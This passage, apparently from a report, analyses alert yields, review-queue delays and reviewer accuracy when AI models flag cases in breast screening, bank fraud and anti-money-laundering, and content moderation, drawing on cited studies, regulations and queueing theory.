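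The number of alerts and the yield also depend on the models' flagging thresholds. Suppose the platform raises both thresholds, so that each model catches 800 harmful cases instead of 900 and wrongly flags 990 harmless ones instead of 2,970. If the models catch 720 of the same harmful cases and share 330 false flags, their disagreements produce 1,480 alerts, of which 160 are harmful. The yield rises from 2.5% to 10.8%, and the review work falls from 202 hours a day to 74. But the number of harmful cases missed by both models rises from 50 to 120, so a high yield can mean that the models flag too little as well as that they are accurate.

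Two judges can also disagree because one flags more cases than the other. If one flags 10% of cases and the other 4%, they must disagree on at least 6%, however good they are. Lowering only one model's threshold can therefore send many more cases to reviewers.

### The GEMINI study

A yield below 1% was workable in GEMINI, an NHS Grampian evaluation by de Vries and colleagues that used a one-way trigger to recheck women whom only the model would have recalled. In live use, 12.4% of cases produced alerts. These 1,345 alerts led to 55 recalls and 11 detected cancers, a yield of 0.8%, or one cancer per 122 alerts. The study's 20% figure is the share of recalled women who had cancer.

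Most of the alerts result from the model's operating point. The model flagged 14.6% of women, while human readers recalled 4.5% in routine reading, so even if the model had flagged every woman the readers recalled, 10.1% of women would still have become alerts. The yield was also bound to be low because the readers had already found 106 cancers, leaving few for the extra review to find.

A member of the study team timed the reviews with a stopwatch:

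| Review time | Alerts | Recalls | Cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 848 (63.0%) | 7 | 3 |
| 30–60 seconds | 357 (26.5%) | 19 | 4 |
| 1–2 minutes | 114 (8.5%) | 19 | 2 |
| 2–5 minutes | 16 (1.2%) | 5 | 2 |
| Not recorded | 10 (0.7%) | 5 | 0 |

About 90% of the reviews took no longer than an ordinary reading of a mammogram. Reviewers spent longer on the doubtful cases, and the share recalled rose from 0.8% of the quickest reviews to 31% of the slowest. If every timed review had lasted the maximum for its time range, the total would have been about 18 hours. Two or three senior readers judged each case, so the reviews took at most about five reader-hours per cancer.

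Reviewers could work this quickly because most alerts had an obvious harmless explanation. In 53.6% of the cases they dismissed, the woman's earlier mammograms showed no notable change. In another 30.2%, the area the model had marked looked benign, and in 7.0% it was a calcified blood vessel. de Vries and colleagues suggest that letting the model consider earlier mammograms could reduce the work further. This would remove alerts that the earlier images already explain, whereas a stricter threshold removes alerts based only on their scores.

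False alerts also put little burden on the women, because reviewers dismissed 1,290 alerts by looking at images, without calling the women back. A bank reviewer who has to telephone the customer can't clear an alert so easily. The finds were valuable, since seven of the 11 cancers were invasive and three of the other four were high-grade. A human arbitrator had already considered four of the 11 during routine screening. The study doesn't yet have the three years of follow-up needed to show whether reviewers dismissed other cancers, so the true yield may be higher than 0.8%.

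The volume was also manageable, averaging 43 alerts a week over about seven months. An IT error kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching the model. Without the error, there would have been roughly 40% more alerts at the same alert rate.

On its own, the extra review increased the number of human readings by 6% and the recall rate by 11.3%. The study's main workflow offset the extra readings by letting the model replace the second reader when it and the first reader both favoured no recall. In that workflow, total readings fell by 31% if one person reviewed each alert, 25% if two did and 19% if three did. These savings are simulated and depend on readers behaving the same way under the new arrangement. A service can therefore offset the work of reviewing low-yield alerts with work saved elsewhere, but using three reviewers per alert instead of one loses more than a third of the saving.

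### What the weakest alerts find

To judge whether all the alerts are worth reviewing, an organisation needs to know what it would lose by dropping those with the lowest scores, which an average yield doesn't show. De Vries and colleagues simulated a stricter threshold for the same women, and *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) simulated one for four Hungarian screening sites. Both studies used versions of the same commercial model and the same one-way trigger, and several of the Hungarian study's authors worked for the model's developer.

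| | Alerts | Recalls | Cancers | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grampian, threshold in use | 1,345 | 55 | 11 | 0.8% |
| Grampian, stricter (simulated) | 896 | 45 | 10 | 1.1% |
| Hungary, threshold in live use | 1,186 | 48 | 11 | 0.9% |
| Hungary, stricter (simulated) | 457 | 24 | 10 | 2.2% |

In Grampian, the 449 alerts between the two thresholds contained one cancer. In Hungary, there was one in 729. The weakest alerts therefore had a yield of about 0.1% to 0.2%, several times lower than the average. One cancer per study is too few for a precise estimate, but the yield was low in both. A service might still find the extra cancer worth the work if its reviews are fast, but perhaps not if it is short of senior readers.

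The Hungarian sites had already tightened their alert threshold once to fit their reviewers' capacity. During a pilot with 9,112 screens, the model produced 1,024 alerts, a rate of 11.2%, and reviewing them led to 22 recalls and 13 detected cancers. With the stricter threshold, the alert rate in live use fell to 7.4%. The share of alerts that led to a detected cancer also fell, from 1.3% to 0.9%, although it had risen in the simulation. By then, routine reading was finding slightly more cancers, which left fewer for the model to add, and one reviewer judged each alert instead of three. A comparison between two periods can therefore mix the effect of the threshold with changes in the readers and the women screened.

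### When the alert rate drifts

A threshold chosen on past cases may produce a different number of alerts on new ones. In GEMINI, the model flagged 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in an earlier retrospective study at the same site. The rate was an eighth higher, equivalent to about 170 more women flagged in the study.

de Vries and colleagues give two possible causes: natural variation in recall rates, or a change in the mammography machines' software before the study began. The model's developer had recommended recalibrating it, but time and governance constraints ruled that out, so the team kept thresholds derived from the older data. It did pause further changes to the machines during the study, because earlier work had suggested that they could affect the model. The study can't separate the two causes.

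A test of Google's mammography model at two London services found a larger shift. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the team set the threshold using images from 2016, then ran the model on new cases in 2023 without showing readers its results. After about two weeks, the model was flagging 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers were recalling 3.8% and 5.3%. The team made the threshold stricter, and the model's rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%.

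The difference between the model's flag rate and the first reader's is the smallest share of women on whom the two could disagree. At the first service, this minimum fell from 7.5% to 2.0% after the correction. At the second, the same kind of correction lowered it only from 7.0% to 5.3%. Rates also varied considerably from week to week, which makes it hard to tell drift from chance when cancers are rare.

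Equipment can have a similar effect. In the same study's historical data, the model flagged 10.9% of women imaged on a newer machine and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one by the same manufacturer.

### Alerts in banking

Published figures on bank alerts come mostly from fixed rules or a single model's score, not from disagreement between models. They show the yields review teams already work with, but they can't predict the yield of a disagreement trigger. *From recovery to balance*, a 2022 report by De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank, says that systems for detecting money laundering usually flag a transaction when an amount, such as a customer's cash deposits, exceeds a set limit. It says these systems produce many false positives and false negatives but gives no rates.

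Industry estimates of the false-positive share are high but imprecise. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* cites estimates above 95%, and Jagtiani and colleagues assume about 90% for a hypothetical bank. Swift, the payment-messaging network, gives a range of 70% to 95% in an undated paper and acknowledges that such data are hard to collect.

Two banks with equally good systems could publish very different yields, because the yield depends on what counts as a find. Swift's other figures put it at 5% to 30% if every alert that isn't a false positive counts, and at 2% to 10% if only alerts that lead to a suspicious transaction report count. Law enforcement agencies reportedly have an immediate use for fewer than a tenth of those reports, so the yield is below 1% if only those count.

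Some systems produce alerts that are mostly worth reviewing. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system that looks for money mules, people whose accounts receive and pass on criminal money. During one month of live use, it sent 302 alerts to three analysts, and 89% were worth pursuing. The existing rules had produced 211 alerts a month with a yield of 61%. The new system found about 270 suspicious accounts in a month instead of about 130, but the comparison wasn't a controlled trial, and the figures for the old rules combine five separate reports. The figures also don't measure how many mules either system missed, which matters because a score trigger can achieve a high yield by flagging only the clearest cases.

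Dutch banks sent nearly 250,000 reports of unusual transactions to the national financial intelligence unit in 2020 and more than 530,000 in 2024, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit (2026). The auditors could not establish how many of these reports concerned actual money laundering. These figures cover only the cases banks chose to report, which were fewer than the alerts their systems raised. Eight banks had the equivalent of 13,000 full-time staff working against money laundering in 2024.

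The Algemene Rekenkamer's full Dutch report, *Gevolgen groot, opbrengsten onbekend* (2026), notes that the increase could come from better detection, or from excessive checks and a focus on quantity. The Netherlands also requires banks to report transactions that are merely unusual, while most EU countries require reports of suspicious ones. Banks therefore have less to investigate, but the intelligence unit has more to sort and doesn't know which reports nobody has examined. A rising number of reports is not good evidence of better detection, just as a falling alert rate is not good evidence of safety.

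American banks and their regulator disagree about how much work each suspicious activity report takes. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crimes bureau, estimates 1.98 hours per report. SIFMA's *Joint Trades to FinCEN* cites a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, that found 21.41 hours. FinCEN's estimate covers preparing and filing the report but not reviewing alerts and turning them into cases, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN underestimates time required to file suspicious activity report*. At Swift's conversion rates, reviewers would open 10 to 50 alerts for every report filed, so the omitted work could be substantial, though the banks' groups have an interest in showing that the burden is heavy.

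### Why reversals don't measure errors

The share of automated decisions that a platform reverses on appeal depends on who appeals and whether the second decision is right, so it doesn't measure the yield of the platform's alerts or the error rate of its models. In the worked example, the platform blocks 1,850 cases a day because both models flag them, and 1,000 of those blocks are wrong. If a fifth of the people wrongly blocked appealed and all of them won, the platform would reverse 200 decisions, or 11% of the blocks, even though 54% were wrong.

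The 50 harmful cases that both models let through also don't show up in appeals from blocked users. A platform could require stronger evidence before its models block anything, then receive fewer appeals and report fewer reversals while missing more harm.

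## The review queue and the cost of delay

In the worked example, 34 reviewers have 204 hours a day to review 202 hours of alerts, a utilisation of 99%. This leaves almost no spare capacity for the hours when alerts arrive faster than usual or take longer to settle.

### Waiting time and utilisation

Suppose one reviewer takes three minutes per alert and a new alert arrives every 3.75 minutes. If both intervals were perfectly regular, no alert would ever wait, and the reviewer would be busy 80% of the time. But real alerts come in bunches, and some reviews run long. The reviewer can't save quiet minutes for later, when five alerts arrive together. A reviewer with 20% of the time spare soon clears a bunch, but with 5% spare, the next bunch usually arrives before the last one is cleared.

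Queueing theory has a simple formula for one reviewer who takes alerts in order of arrival. It assumes that alerts arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones:

average time from arrival to verdict = average review time / (1 − utilisation).

Including the wait, a three-minute review therefore takes 15 minutes at 80% utilisation and 60 minutes at 95%. At 100% the formula has no finite answer, because the queue keeps growing.

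| Utilisation | One reviewer: average time | One reviewer: share taking over 30 minutes | Ten reviewers sharing a queue: average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 minutes | 1% | 3.0 minutes |
| 80% | 15 minutes | 14% | 3.6 minutes |
| 90% | 30 minutes | 37% | 5.0 minutes |
| 95% | 60 minutes | 61% | 8.0 minutes |
| 99% | 5 hours | 90% | 32 minutes |

The ten reviewers in the last column handle ten times as many alerts as the single reviewer, so each of them is just as busy. Alerts wait less because the ten reviewers share one queue. If each had a separate queue, one reviewer could sit idle while alerts waited behind a colleague. With a shared queue, waits still rise steeply, but the rise starts at a higher utilisation, so a large team can safely be busier than a small one. A service loses some of this benefit when only a few of its staff are qualified to settle disagreements, as in breast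 screening arbitration.

More consistent review times also shorten the wait. If every review took exactly three minutes, alerts would wait half as long for the single reviewer to get to them.

All these figures assume that alerts arrive at a steady rate, but a daily peak can cause long waits even when average utilisation looks safe. The invented bank had ten reviewers, 620 five-minute alerts and a utilisation of 86% over six hours. If half the alerts arrived within two of those hours, they would bring almost 26 hours of work when the team could do only 20. About 70 alerts would be waiting at the end of the peak, and the newest would wait 35 minutes for a reviewer.

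### Priority rules

Reviewing urgent alerts first adds no capacity, so other alerts must wait longer. When the single reviewer at 90% utilisation takes alerts in order of arrival, the average alert waits 27 minutes before its review begins. If the system marks a fifth of alerts as urgent and the reviewer takes those first, without interrupting a review already under way, the urgent alerts wait about 3 minutes on average and the others about 33, so the overall average is still 27 minutes.

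The benefit shrinks as the system marks more alerts as urgent. If it marked 80%, those alerts would wait almost 10 minutes and the other 20% would wait 96 minutes. An urgent case that the system failed to mark would be in that 20%, and would wait far longer than it would without a priority rule.

Taking the quickest reviews first reduces the average wait, because fewer cases are stuck behind a long one, but it leaves the hard cases until last. In the GEMINI breast screening study, the slowest reviews were the most likely to end in a recall, so a service that could predict review times and put the quick cases first might delay results for the women who most needed them.

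### AI triage in radiology

Hospitals use AI triage to move scans with suspected urgent findings up the radiologists' reading list. A single model's flag triggers the move, rather than a disagreement between models, and radiologists still read every scan. Even so, the measured effects on waiting times show when reordering a human queue helps.

Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, a study led by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, compared reporting times at one academic medical centre before and after it installed a triage model. The model looked for blood clots in the lungs on 11,252 chest CT scans. For patients who had a clot, the time from scan to first report changed as follows:

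| | Before | After | Observed saving | Saving predicted by simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 68.9 minutes | 46.7 minutes | 22.2 minutes | 29.6 minutes |
| Nights, weekends and holidays | 44.8 minutes | 42.0 minutes | 2.8 minutes (not significant) | 2.1 minutes |

The difference comes from utilisation. A new scan of any type reached these radiologists every 2.17 minutes on average in working hours and every 3.19 minutes at other times, and an average reading took a little over six minutes. With three radiologists on duty, as the simulation assumed, each would be busy about 95% of the time in working hours and 64% outside them. At the lower utilisation few scans are waiting, so moving one to the front of the queue saves almost no time.

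In the simulation, adding a fourth radiologist during working hours reduced the time saved by triage to nearly zero, because the queue almost disappeared. With one fewer radiologist outside working hours and scans arriving slightly less often than observed, triage would have saved nearly an hour. A hospital may therefore save a lot of time with a triage model because it is short of staff. The time saved also depended on the flagging threshold. As the model flagged more scans, the time saved grew, then levelled off, then fell to zero when the model flagged every scan.

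The observed result comes from a before-and-after comparison at a single hospital, and the period after installation included the first two years of the pandemic. Thompson and colleagues had to discard 5,327 scans, nearly a third of the original set, because staff had entered scan times later than the report times. They couldn't observe how many radiologists were reading at any moment and assumed there were three, so the close match between prediction and observation depends partly on that assumption.

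Differences in workload could explain why earlier studies disagree. Thompson and colleagues cite three estimates of the time saved on suspected lung clots, ranging from 7 to 12 minutes, and only one was statistically significant. The largest effect was for unsuspected clots on scans ordered for other reasons. In one hospital, the median time to report these fell from more than five days to about two and a half hours, although another study found no significant change.

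*Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023) sets out the queueing theory. The time a triage model saves depends on how common the disease is, how fast scans arrive, how many radiologists read them and how quickly, the model's sensitivity and specificity, and whether other emergencies take priority over the scans it flags. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) extends the simulation to several triage models working on one reading list, including a case with four models and nine conditions. It addresses a concern dating from the first approved triage device that prioritizing patients with one disease may delay patients with another urgent condition.

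A randomised trial, LungIMPACT, tested whether reading chest X-rays faster leads to faster diagnosis. It covered 93,326 X-rays at five English hospital trusts, according to UCLH (2026), the London trust that led it. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* explains that the trial randomly assigned whole weekdays to AI triage or routine care. On triage days, the model moved abnormal X-rays up the queue so that they would be read sooner.

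In a trial that used AI to triage chest X-rays, the median time to a radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34. But among the 558 patients with lung cancer, the median time to diagnosis was 44 days with triage and 46 without, a difference that wasn't significant. Patients still had to wait for a CT scan, a clinic appointment and a meeting of specialists, so saving 13 hours on the report made little difference to a process that took six weeks. Only 477 scans in the whole trial met the health service's standard of a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, concluded that hospitals should not use AI to reorder the reading list in this setting.

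Disagreements between the model and the radiologist may matter more in this trial than triage. The two differed on 30% of X-rays, and experts carried out 28,000 reviews of these discrepancies. The median time to diagnosis was 38 days for cancer patients whose X-rays both had judged abnormal, and 106 days for the 53 whose X-rays only the model had flagged. Reading those 53 patients' X-rays sooner wouldn't have helped if the radiologist still reported them as normal. Sending disagreements to a second radiologist would have given these X-rays another reading, though it is unclear how many of the cancers that radiologist would have seen. With 30% of X-rays needing a second opinion, the reviews would also create a substantial queue.

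### What a delay costs

If the platform leaves a harmful post visible during review, a reviewer who reaches it sooner prevents more harm, and even a late review prevents some. If the platform instead hides posts until a reviewer approves them, the delay harms users whose posts are harmless.

A suspicious payment is different because the money is safe while the bank holds it. If the hold lasts 30 minutes, a verdict after 29 minutes prevents the fraud as well as a verdict after one, but a verdict after 31 may be useless if the bank has released the payment by default. Payments on Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, become final within seconds. In one case that the central bank used for training, the criminals began moving the money on after two to four minutes. Jagtiani and colleagues therefore want banks to gain time before a payment leaves.

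During that hold, an honest customer may miss a deadline, lose a purchase or have to pay interest. At a yield of 3%, as in the invented bank, 97% of the people whose payments wait for review are honest, so a longer hold window protects a few customers but makes many others wait longer.

For medical images, the harm from delay depends on the disease. Breast screening arbitration can take days, but a patient with a clot in the lungs may need treatment at once. Extra reviewers are therefore worth more where a few hours' delay can change the outcome.

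### Legal limits on holding payments

The European Union's law on instant payments in euros leaves no time for human review after the payer's bank receives the order, because the recipient's bank must make the money available within 10 seconds of that moment. If the payer's bank gets no confirmation within those 10 seconds, it must immediately restore the payer's account. Banks in the euro area have had to offer sending and receiving of instant payments since 9 October 2025, while banks elsewhere in the EU have until 9 July 2027 to offer sending.

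Models must therefore decide alone whether to send or refuse an instant payment. The law lets the customer and the bank agree on a later time for the transfer, and the 10 seconds then start at that time. A bank could use this to gain time for a review, but a customer who is following a fraudster's instructions may not agree to the delay.

British banks have far longer. They must usually credit the recipient by the end of the business day after they receive the order, according to the RPC, a body that scrutinises British regulation. The Treasury's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, in force since 30 October 2024, let a bank delay a suspicious payment until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order. The regulations apply to sterling payments within the United Kingdom that the payer has authorised.

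To delay a payment, the bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer, and must establish them by the end of the next business day. It may use the delay only to contact the customer or others who can help it decide, and for no longer than it needs. It must tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it and what the customer has to do, unless doing so would be unlawful. It must also cover any charges or interest the delay causes the customer, even if it then refuses the payment.

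The regulations don't define reasonable grounds. If only 3% of the payments that two models disagree on turn out to be fraudulent, a disagreement might not be enough, so a reviewer might have to look at the alert before the bank could use the longer delay. The regulations also set no default action for a payment still in doubt on the fourth day.

Brazil's limits lie between the European and British ones. Banco Central do Brasil's *Manual de Tempos do Pix* gives the payer's bank up to 30 minutes to authorise a suspicious payment between 8 am and 8 pm on business days, and 60 minutes at other times. The bank must notify the payer and let them cancel while it investigates. Once the money arrives, the recipient's bank can block it for up to 72 hours if it suspects fraud, according to the central bank's guide to recovering stolen funds.

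A team with a 30-minute window needs to limit how many reviews take longer than that, and average waiting time is a poor guide to how many do. In the single-reviewer example, an average of 15 minutes would still leave 14% of alerts unresolved when the window closed.

### Fraud review under a deadline: PixSim

*PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source simulator of Pix, built to study this problem. Pix handled about 5.9 billion transfers a month in 2025. When banks accepted victims' fraud claims, the official recovery process returned only 9% of the money, mostly because the receiving accounts were already empty.

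The simulator has 1.08 million accounts and generates about 36 million transfers in 30 days. One model scores every transfer, and a rule then lets it pass, blocks it or sends it to an analyst. Alerts come from this score rather than from disagreement between models, and all the results are simulated. Analysts take alerts in order of arrival. If they don't reach a verdict within an alert's 30- or 60-minute window, the payment settles. Zeimarani and colleagues describe this default as a regulatory requirement, but the suspicious-payments section of the central bank's manual sets only the time limit.

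The main comparison is between a fixed rule and a queue-aware rule. The fixed rule sends transfers that score above one threshold to an analyst and blocks those above a higher threshold without review. The queue-aware rule never blocks automatically, and raises the score needed for an alert as the queue grows. With six analysts, enough to keep utilisation at about 80%, 12% of the money that victims had sent was lost under the fixed rule, compared with 22% under the queue-aware rule and 78% with no intervention.

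Those results assume that the number of analysts on duty rises and falls with the number of transfers. When the simulator spread the same working hours evenly over the day and night, the fixed rule's alerts that expired without a verdict rose from 2% to 52%, and its losses from 12% to 27%. An operator with evenly spread shifts could therefore cut losses substantially by matching the rota to transfer volume, without more staff or a better model.

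Reducing the team had a similar effect. The table gives averages over ten simulated runs:

| Analysts | Fixed rule: alerts expired | Fixed rule: money lost | Queue-aware rule: alerts expired | Queue-aware rule: money lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2% | 13% | 1% | 22% |
| 5 | 19% | 18% | 1% | 22% |
| 4 | 59% | 29% | 3% | 24% |
| 3 | 77% | 34% | 12% | 32% |

With the fixed rule, halving the team cut the share of alerts settled in time from 98% to 23%, so the remaining analysts also settled fewer alerts each, on average, before the deadline. The order of work probably explains much of this. In an overloaded queue, analysts who always open the oldest alert are working on the one closest to expiry, and may finish after the payment has gone through. Taking newer alerts first, or dropping those that can't be finished in time, might avoid some of the waste, but the study didn't test either.

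Across 20 runs with three analysts, the fixed rule's advantage of 10 percentage points disappeared, and the two rules lost almost the same amount, 32.0% and 31.4%. In the table, the queue-aware rule appears better with four analysts, but Zeimarani and colleagues couldn't confirm this in ten new runs. When the team was small, the queue-aware rule did stop more of the money before it left the victim's account, 40% compared with 24% for the fixed rule.

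A surge in fraud can also overwhelm the team. With five times as much fraud and the same six analysts, every rule stopped only 9% to 16% of the money before settlement, and losses rose to between 37% and 59%. Criminals might deliberately create such an overload.

The most important inputs for staffing are assumptions. The simulator uses a median review time of six minutes, which has no public source. If real reviews took a quarter longer, the six-person team would have no spare capacity. Zeimarani and colleagues also assume that analysts refuse 55% of payments caused by social engineering, in which a fraudster persuades the victim to pay, and 85% of those made by someone who has taken over the account. They assume analysts wrongly refuse 3% of legitimate payments. Different values could change the losses and the ranking of the rules.

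The loss figures are also optimistic for a single bank, because in the simulation every bank in the country uses the same rule. With six analysts, the fixed rule stopped 57% of the money before it left the victim's account. Another 23% was recoverable only because the rule also stopped the criminals' next transfers. The simulated recovery rate for 2025 was 9.6%, close to the actual 9.0%, but the simulator did not reproduce the higher rate of early 2026. It is more useful for showing how staffing affects expiry than for estimating exact losses.

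### Matching alerts to the state of the queue

PixSim's queue-aware rule is a rough way to adjust alerts to capacity. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) develops a more principled one, motivated by the scale of social media. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month in mid-2023 and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer each month.

In their model, each post has a type k, which the AI can see, and a true cost for each period it stays visible, which only a human reviewer can see. The cost is positive for a harmful post and negative for a harmless one, which the platform should keep. When a post arrives, the AI keeps or removes it based on the average cost of its type, and decides whether to put it in the review queue. A reviewer who gets to the post within its lifetime of ℓₖ periods can reverse a wrong decision.

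Without review, the expected loss per period is

rₖ = the smaller of (expected harm from keeping the post) and (expected loss from removing it).

A review can avoid this loss for the rest of the post's lifetime, so the possible saving is rₖℓₖ. But each post that joins the queue also delays later ones. Lykouris and Weng estimate this added congestion by the number of posts of the same type already waiting, and admit a new post if

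weight × rₖℓₖ > number of type-k posts waiting.

Suppose posts of one type have a cost of +1 with a probability of 40% and −1 with a probability of 60%. They are harmless on average, so the AI keeps them, and the expected loss is 0.4 per period. Posts of a second type have a cost of +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. The AI has no basis for choosing whether to keep these, but a mistake matters little, so the expected loss is only 0.05 per period. If both types have a lifetime of 100 periods, the possible savings from review are 40 and 5. With a weight of one half, the system admits a post of the first type to the queue while fewer than 20 posts of that type are waiting, and a post of the second type while fewer than three of that type are waiting.

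Most platforms instead send posts to reviewers when the model's estimate falls between two fixed thresholds. This would favour the second type, whose average cost is exactly on the borderline, although reviewing the first type saves eight times as much. Fixed thresholds also can't adjust to load. When load is high, they send reviewers more posts than they can reach in time, and when it is low, they leave reviewers idle while the AI makes mistakes on posts just outside the thresholds. A plain disagreement trigger has the same weakness, because it sends every disputed case to the queue however many are already waiting.

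The rule depends on how costs vary within each type, which a platform can learn only from reviewed posts. If reviewers never see a type of post, the AI may go on misclassifying it. Lykouris and Weng's system therefore sends some posts to review mainly because their labels improve the AI's decisions on later posts. When the data are too sparse to show whether the AI should keep or remove a certain type of post, the system sends one to a separate queue that reviewers must serve first. That queue never holds more than one post, so these reviews can't use up the team's capacity.

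The mathematical results concern regret, the average loss per period in excess of an idealised benchmark's. The benchmark assumes the same review capacity, known losses for each type, and no loss from admitted posts while they wait. In the table, ℓ is the longest lifetime of any post, K is the number of types and T is the number of periods. O marks an upper bound up to a constant factor, and Ω marks a lower bound up to a constant factor. Õ is like O but also omits logarithmic factors.

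| Policy | Average regret | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Only AI decisions, or sending everything to people | Ω(ℓ) | Can grow in proportion to the longest lifetime |
| Any deterministic policy | Ω(√ℓ) | No such policy can guarantee better than the square root |
| Queue-based admission, costs of each type known | O(√(Kℓ)) | Grows only with the square root of the lifetime |
| Queue-based admission, costs learned from reviews | Õ(√(Kℓ) + Kℓ/√T) | Adds a cost of learning that fades over time |

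If posts stayed relevant for 100 times as long, the guaranteed limit on the known-cost policy's regret would rise tenfold, while the regret of the simple policies could rise a hundredfold. A platform may have too many types to learn about each separately, so a further version groups types that take a similar time to review and predicts their costs from shared features. Its limit depends on the number of groups and features instead of K.

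These are guarantees about how losses grow in the model, not estimates of what a platform would save. The model assumes that reviewers are always right and that a post does the same harm in every period of its lifetime. Many posts get most of their views early, which would make a quick review more valuable than the model implies. Lykouris and Weng tested the policies only in simulations, not on a working platform. In those simulations, queue-based admission did substantially better than rules that ignored congestion.

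## How workload, rare targets and false alerts change reviewers' accuracy

In PixSim, analysts' accuracy stays the same however many payments they have already checked, and Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers never make mistakes. Real reviewers' accuracy depends on the work they are given. Four separate effects can lower it, although people often blame fatigue. Attention can fade over a long watch. Reviewers can also miss more targets when targets are rare, discount a source that usually raises false alarms, or decide too quickly when a backlog builds up. These effects need different remedies, since a break may restore attention but doesn't change how rare fraud is.

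### Long watches

Psychologists call a fall in detection over time the vigilance decrement. During the Second World War, radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. N. H. Mackworth then studied the effect in the laboratory by having Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report each time it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour, so he recommended limiting such shifts to 30 minutes (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*). Some theories hold that constant watching uses up mental resources, others that the task gives the mind too little to do.

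English breast screening offered a way to test this in real work, because two readers examine the same batch of mammograms, typically about 35. If both tire towards the end of a batch, they will miss cancers in the same women. If the second reader works through the batch backwards, at least one should be fresh for each woman. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues tested this idea in a randomised trial with 360 readers at 46 centres and 1,194,147 women (*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, 2016).

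| | Opposite order | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 5,272 (0.88%) | 5,212 (0.87%) |
| Women recalled | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% |

None of these differences was significant. The disagreement rate matters because disagreements went to arbitration. If fresh readers had been catching what tired ones missed, reading in opposite orders should have produced more disagreements. At 30 of the centres the second reader could see the first reader's decision, which might have hidden an effect, but there was no gain at the 16 centres with blind reading either.

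A batch takes only 20 to 30 minutes, however, so readers in the trial might have finished each one just as their attention began to fade. The 2024 analysis therefore joined batches that a reader had worked through without a 20-minute break. It followed readers through up to 200 women in a row, which took most of them more than two hours, and included cancers detected within three years of screening. Readers found the same share of cancers throughout, but the share of women they wanted to recall fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and their average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55. In a programme that screens two million women a year, that difference in recalls would amount to 28,400 women.

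This second analysis is observational, since readers chose when to take breaks. But recalls fell in the same way when readers worked through a batch backwards, so the order of the women doesn't explain the pattern. In a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, radiologists' cancer detection did fall slightly over the first 100 cases, by 0.2 per 1,000 women (about 5%), while false recalls fell by 10 per 1,000 (19%). In both countries, readers seem to have become less willing to recall women as they went on. Whether this makes them miss more cancers depends on how many of the women they no longer recall have cancer.

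Several differences could explain why the laboratory results didn't carry over. An observer who looked away could miss Mackworth's signal, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader moves on. Mammogram readers are also specialists who set their own pace, and they know that a miss could harm someone. A fraud analyst with a case file is closer to a mammogram reader than to a radar operator in these respects, although the hold window limits the analyst's control over pace. The laboratory evidence is probably the better guide to how well a person watching live video will perform.

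### Rare targets

When targets become rare, people miss a larger share of them. In an artificial baggage-screening task, cutting the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too.

Searchers probably miss rare targets more often because, when they expect to find nothing, they stop looking sooner and want stronger evidence before calling something a target. Both can happen without fatigue. The English trial is not evidence against this effect, because it compared reading orders and didn't vary how common cancer was. Readers could have missed some cancers because cancer is rare and still have missed the same share at the start and end of a session.

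The relevant rate for a reviewer is the share of alerts that contain a target, not the base rate across all cases. A disagreement trigger may not raise that share much. In the invented platform it raised the share of harmful cases only from 1% to 2.5%, and cancers were about as rare among the GEMINI alerts as in ordinary screening. Targets therefore remain rare in the cases these reviewers see, and laboratory studies find high miss rates when targets are rare.

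Telling reviewers the outcome of each case can make them more reluctant to report rare targets. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which participants looked for road hazards or abnormal blood cells. When targets were rare, participants became more reluctant to report them only if they learned after each case whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find. In a simulated mammography task, feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them too ready to report cancer. A bank that tells its analysts how each alert turned out may therefore be making them more inclined to clear alerts, although without any feedback they can't learn from their mistakes.

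### Alerts that are usually false

The cry-wolf effect concerns trust in the source of an alert. Designers set alarm thresholds low to miss as little as possible, so most alarms are false. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes how operators then tend to lose trust in the system and respond more slowly and less often. In a low-yield queue, this effect and the rare-target effect occur together, because the harmless cases that make targets rare are also false alerts.

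The first few false alarms may weaken people's responses to warnings more than later ones do. In an experiment on warnings of approaching emergency vehicles, *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers who had received two true warnings moved over faster at the third than drivers who had received a false one. It made no difference whether they had received one false warning or two. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* likewise found that participants ignored warning sounds whether or not the sounds were fairly reliable, though it cites other studies in which people responded better to more reliable warnings.

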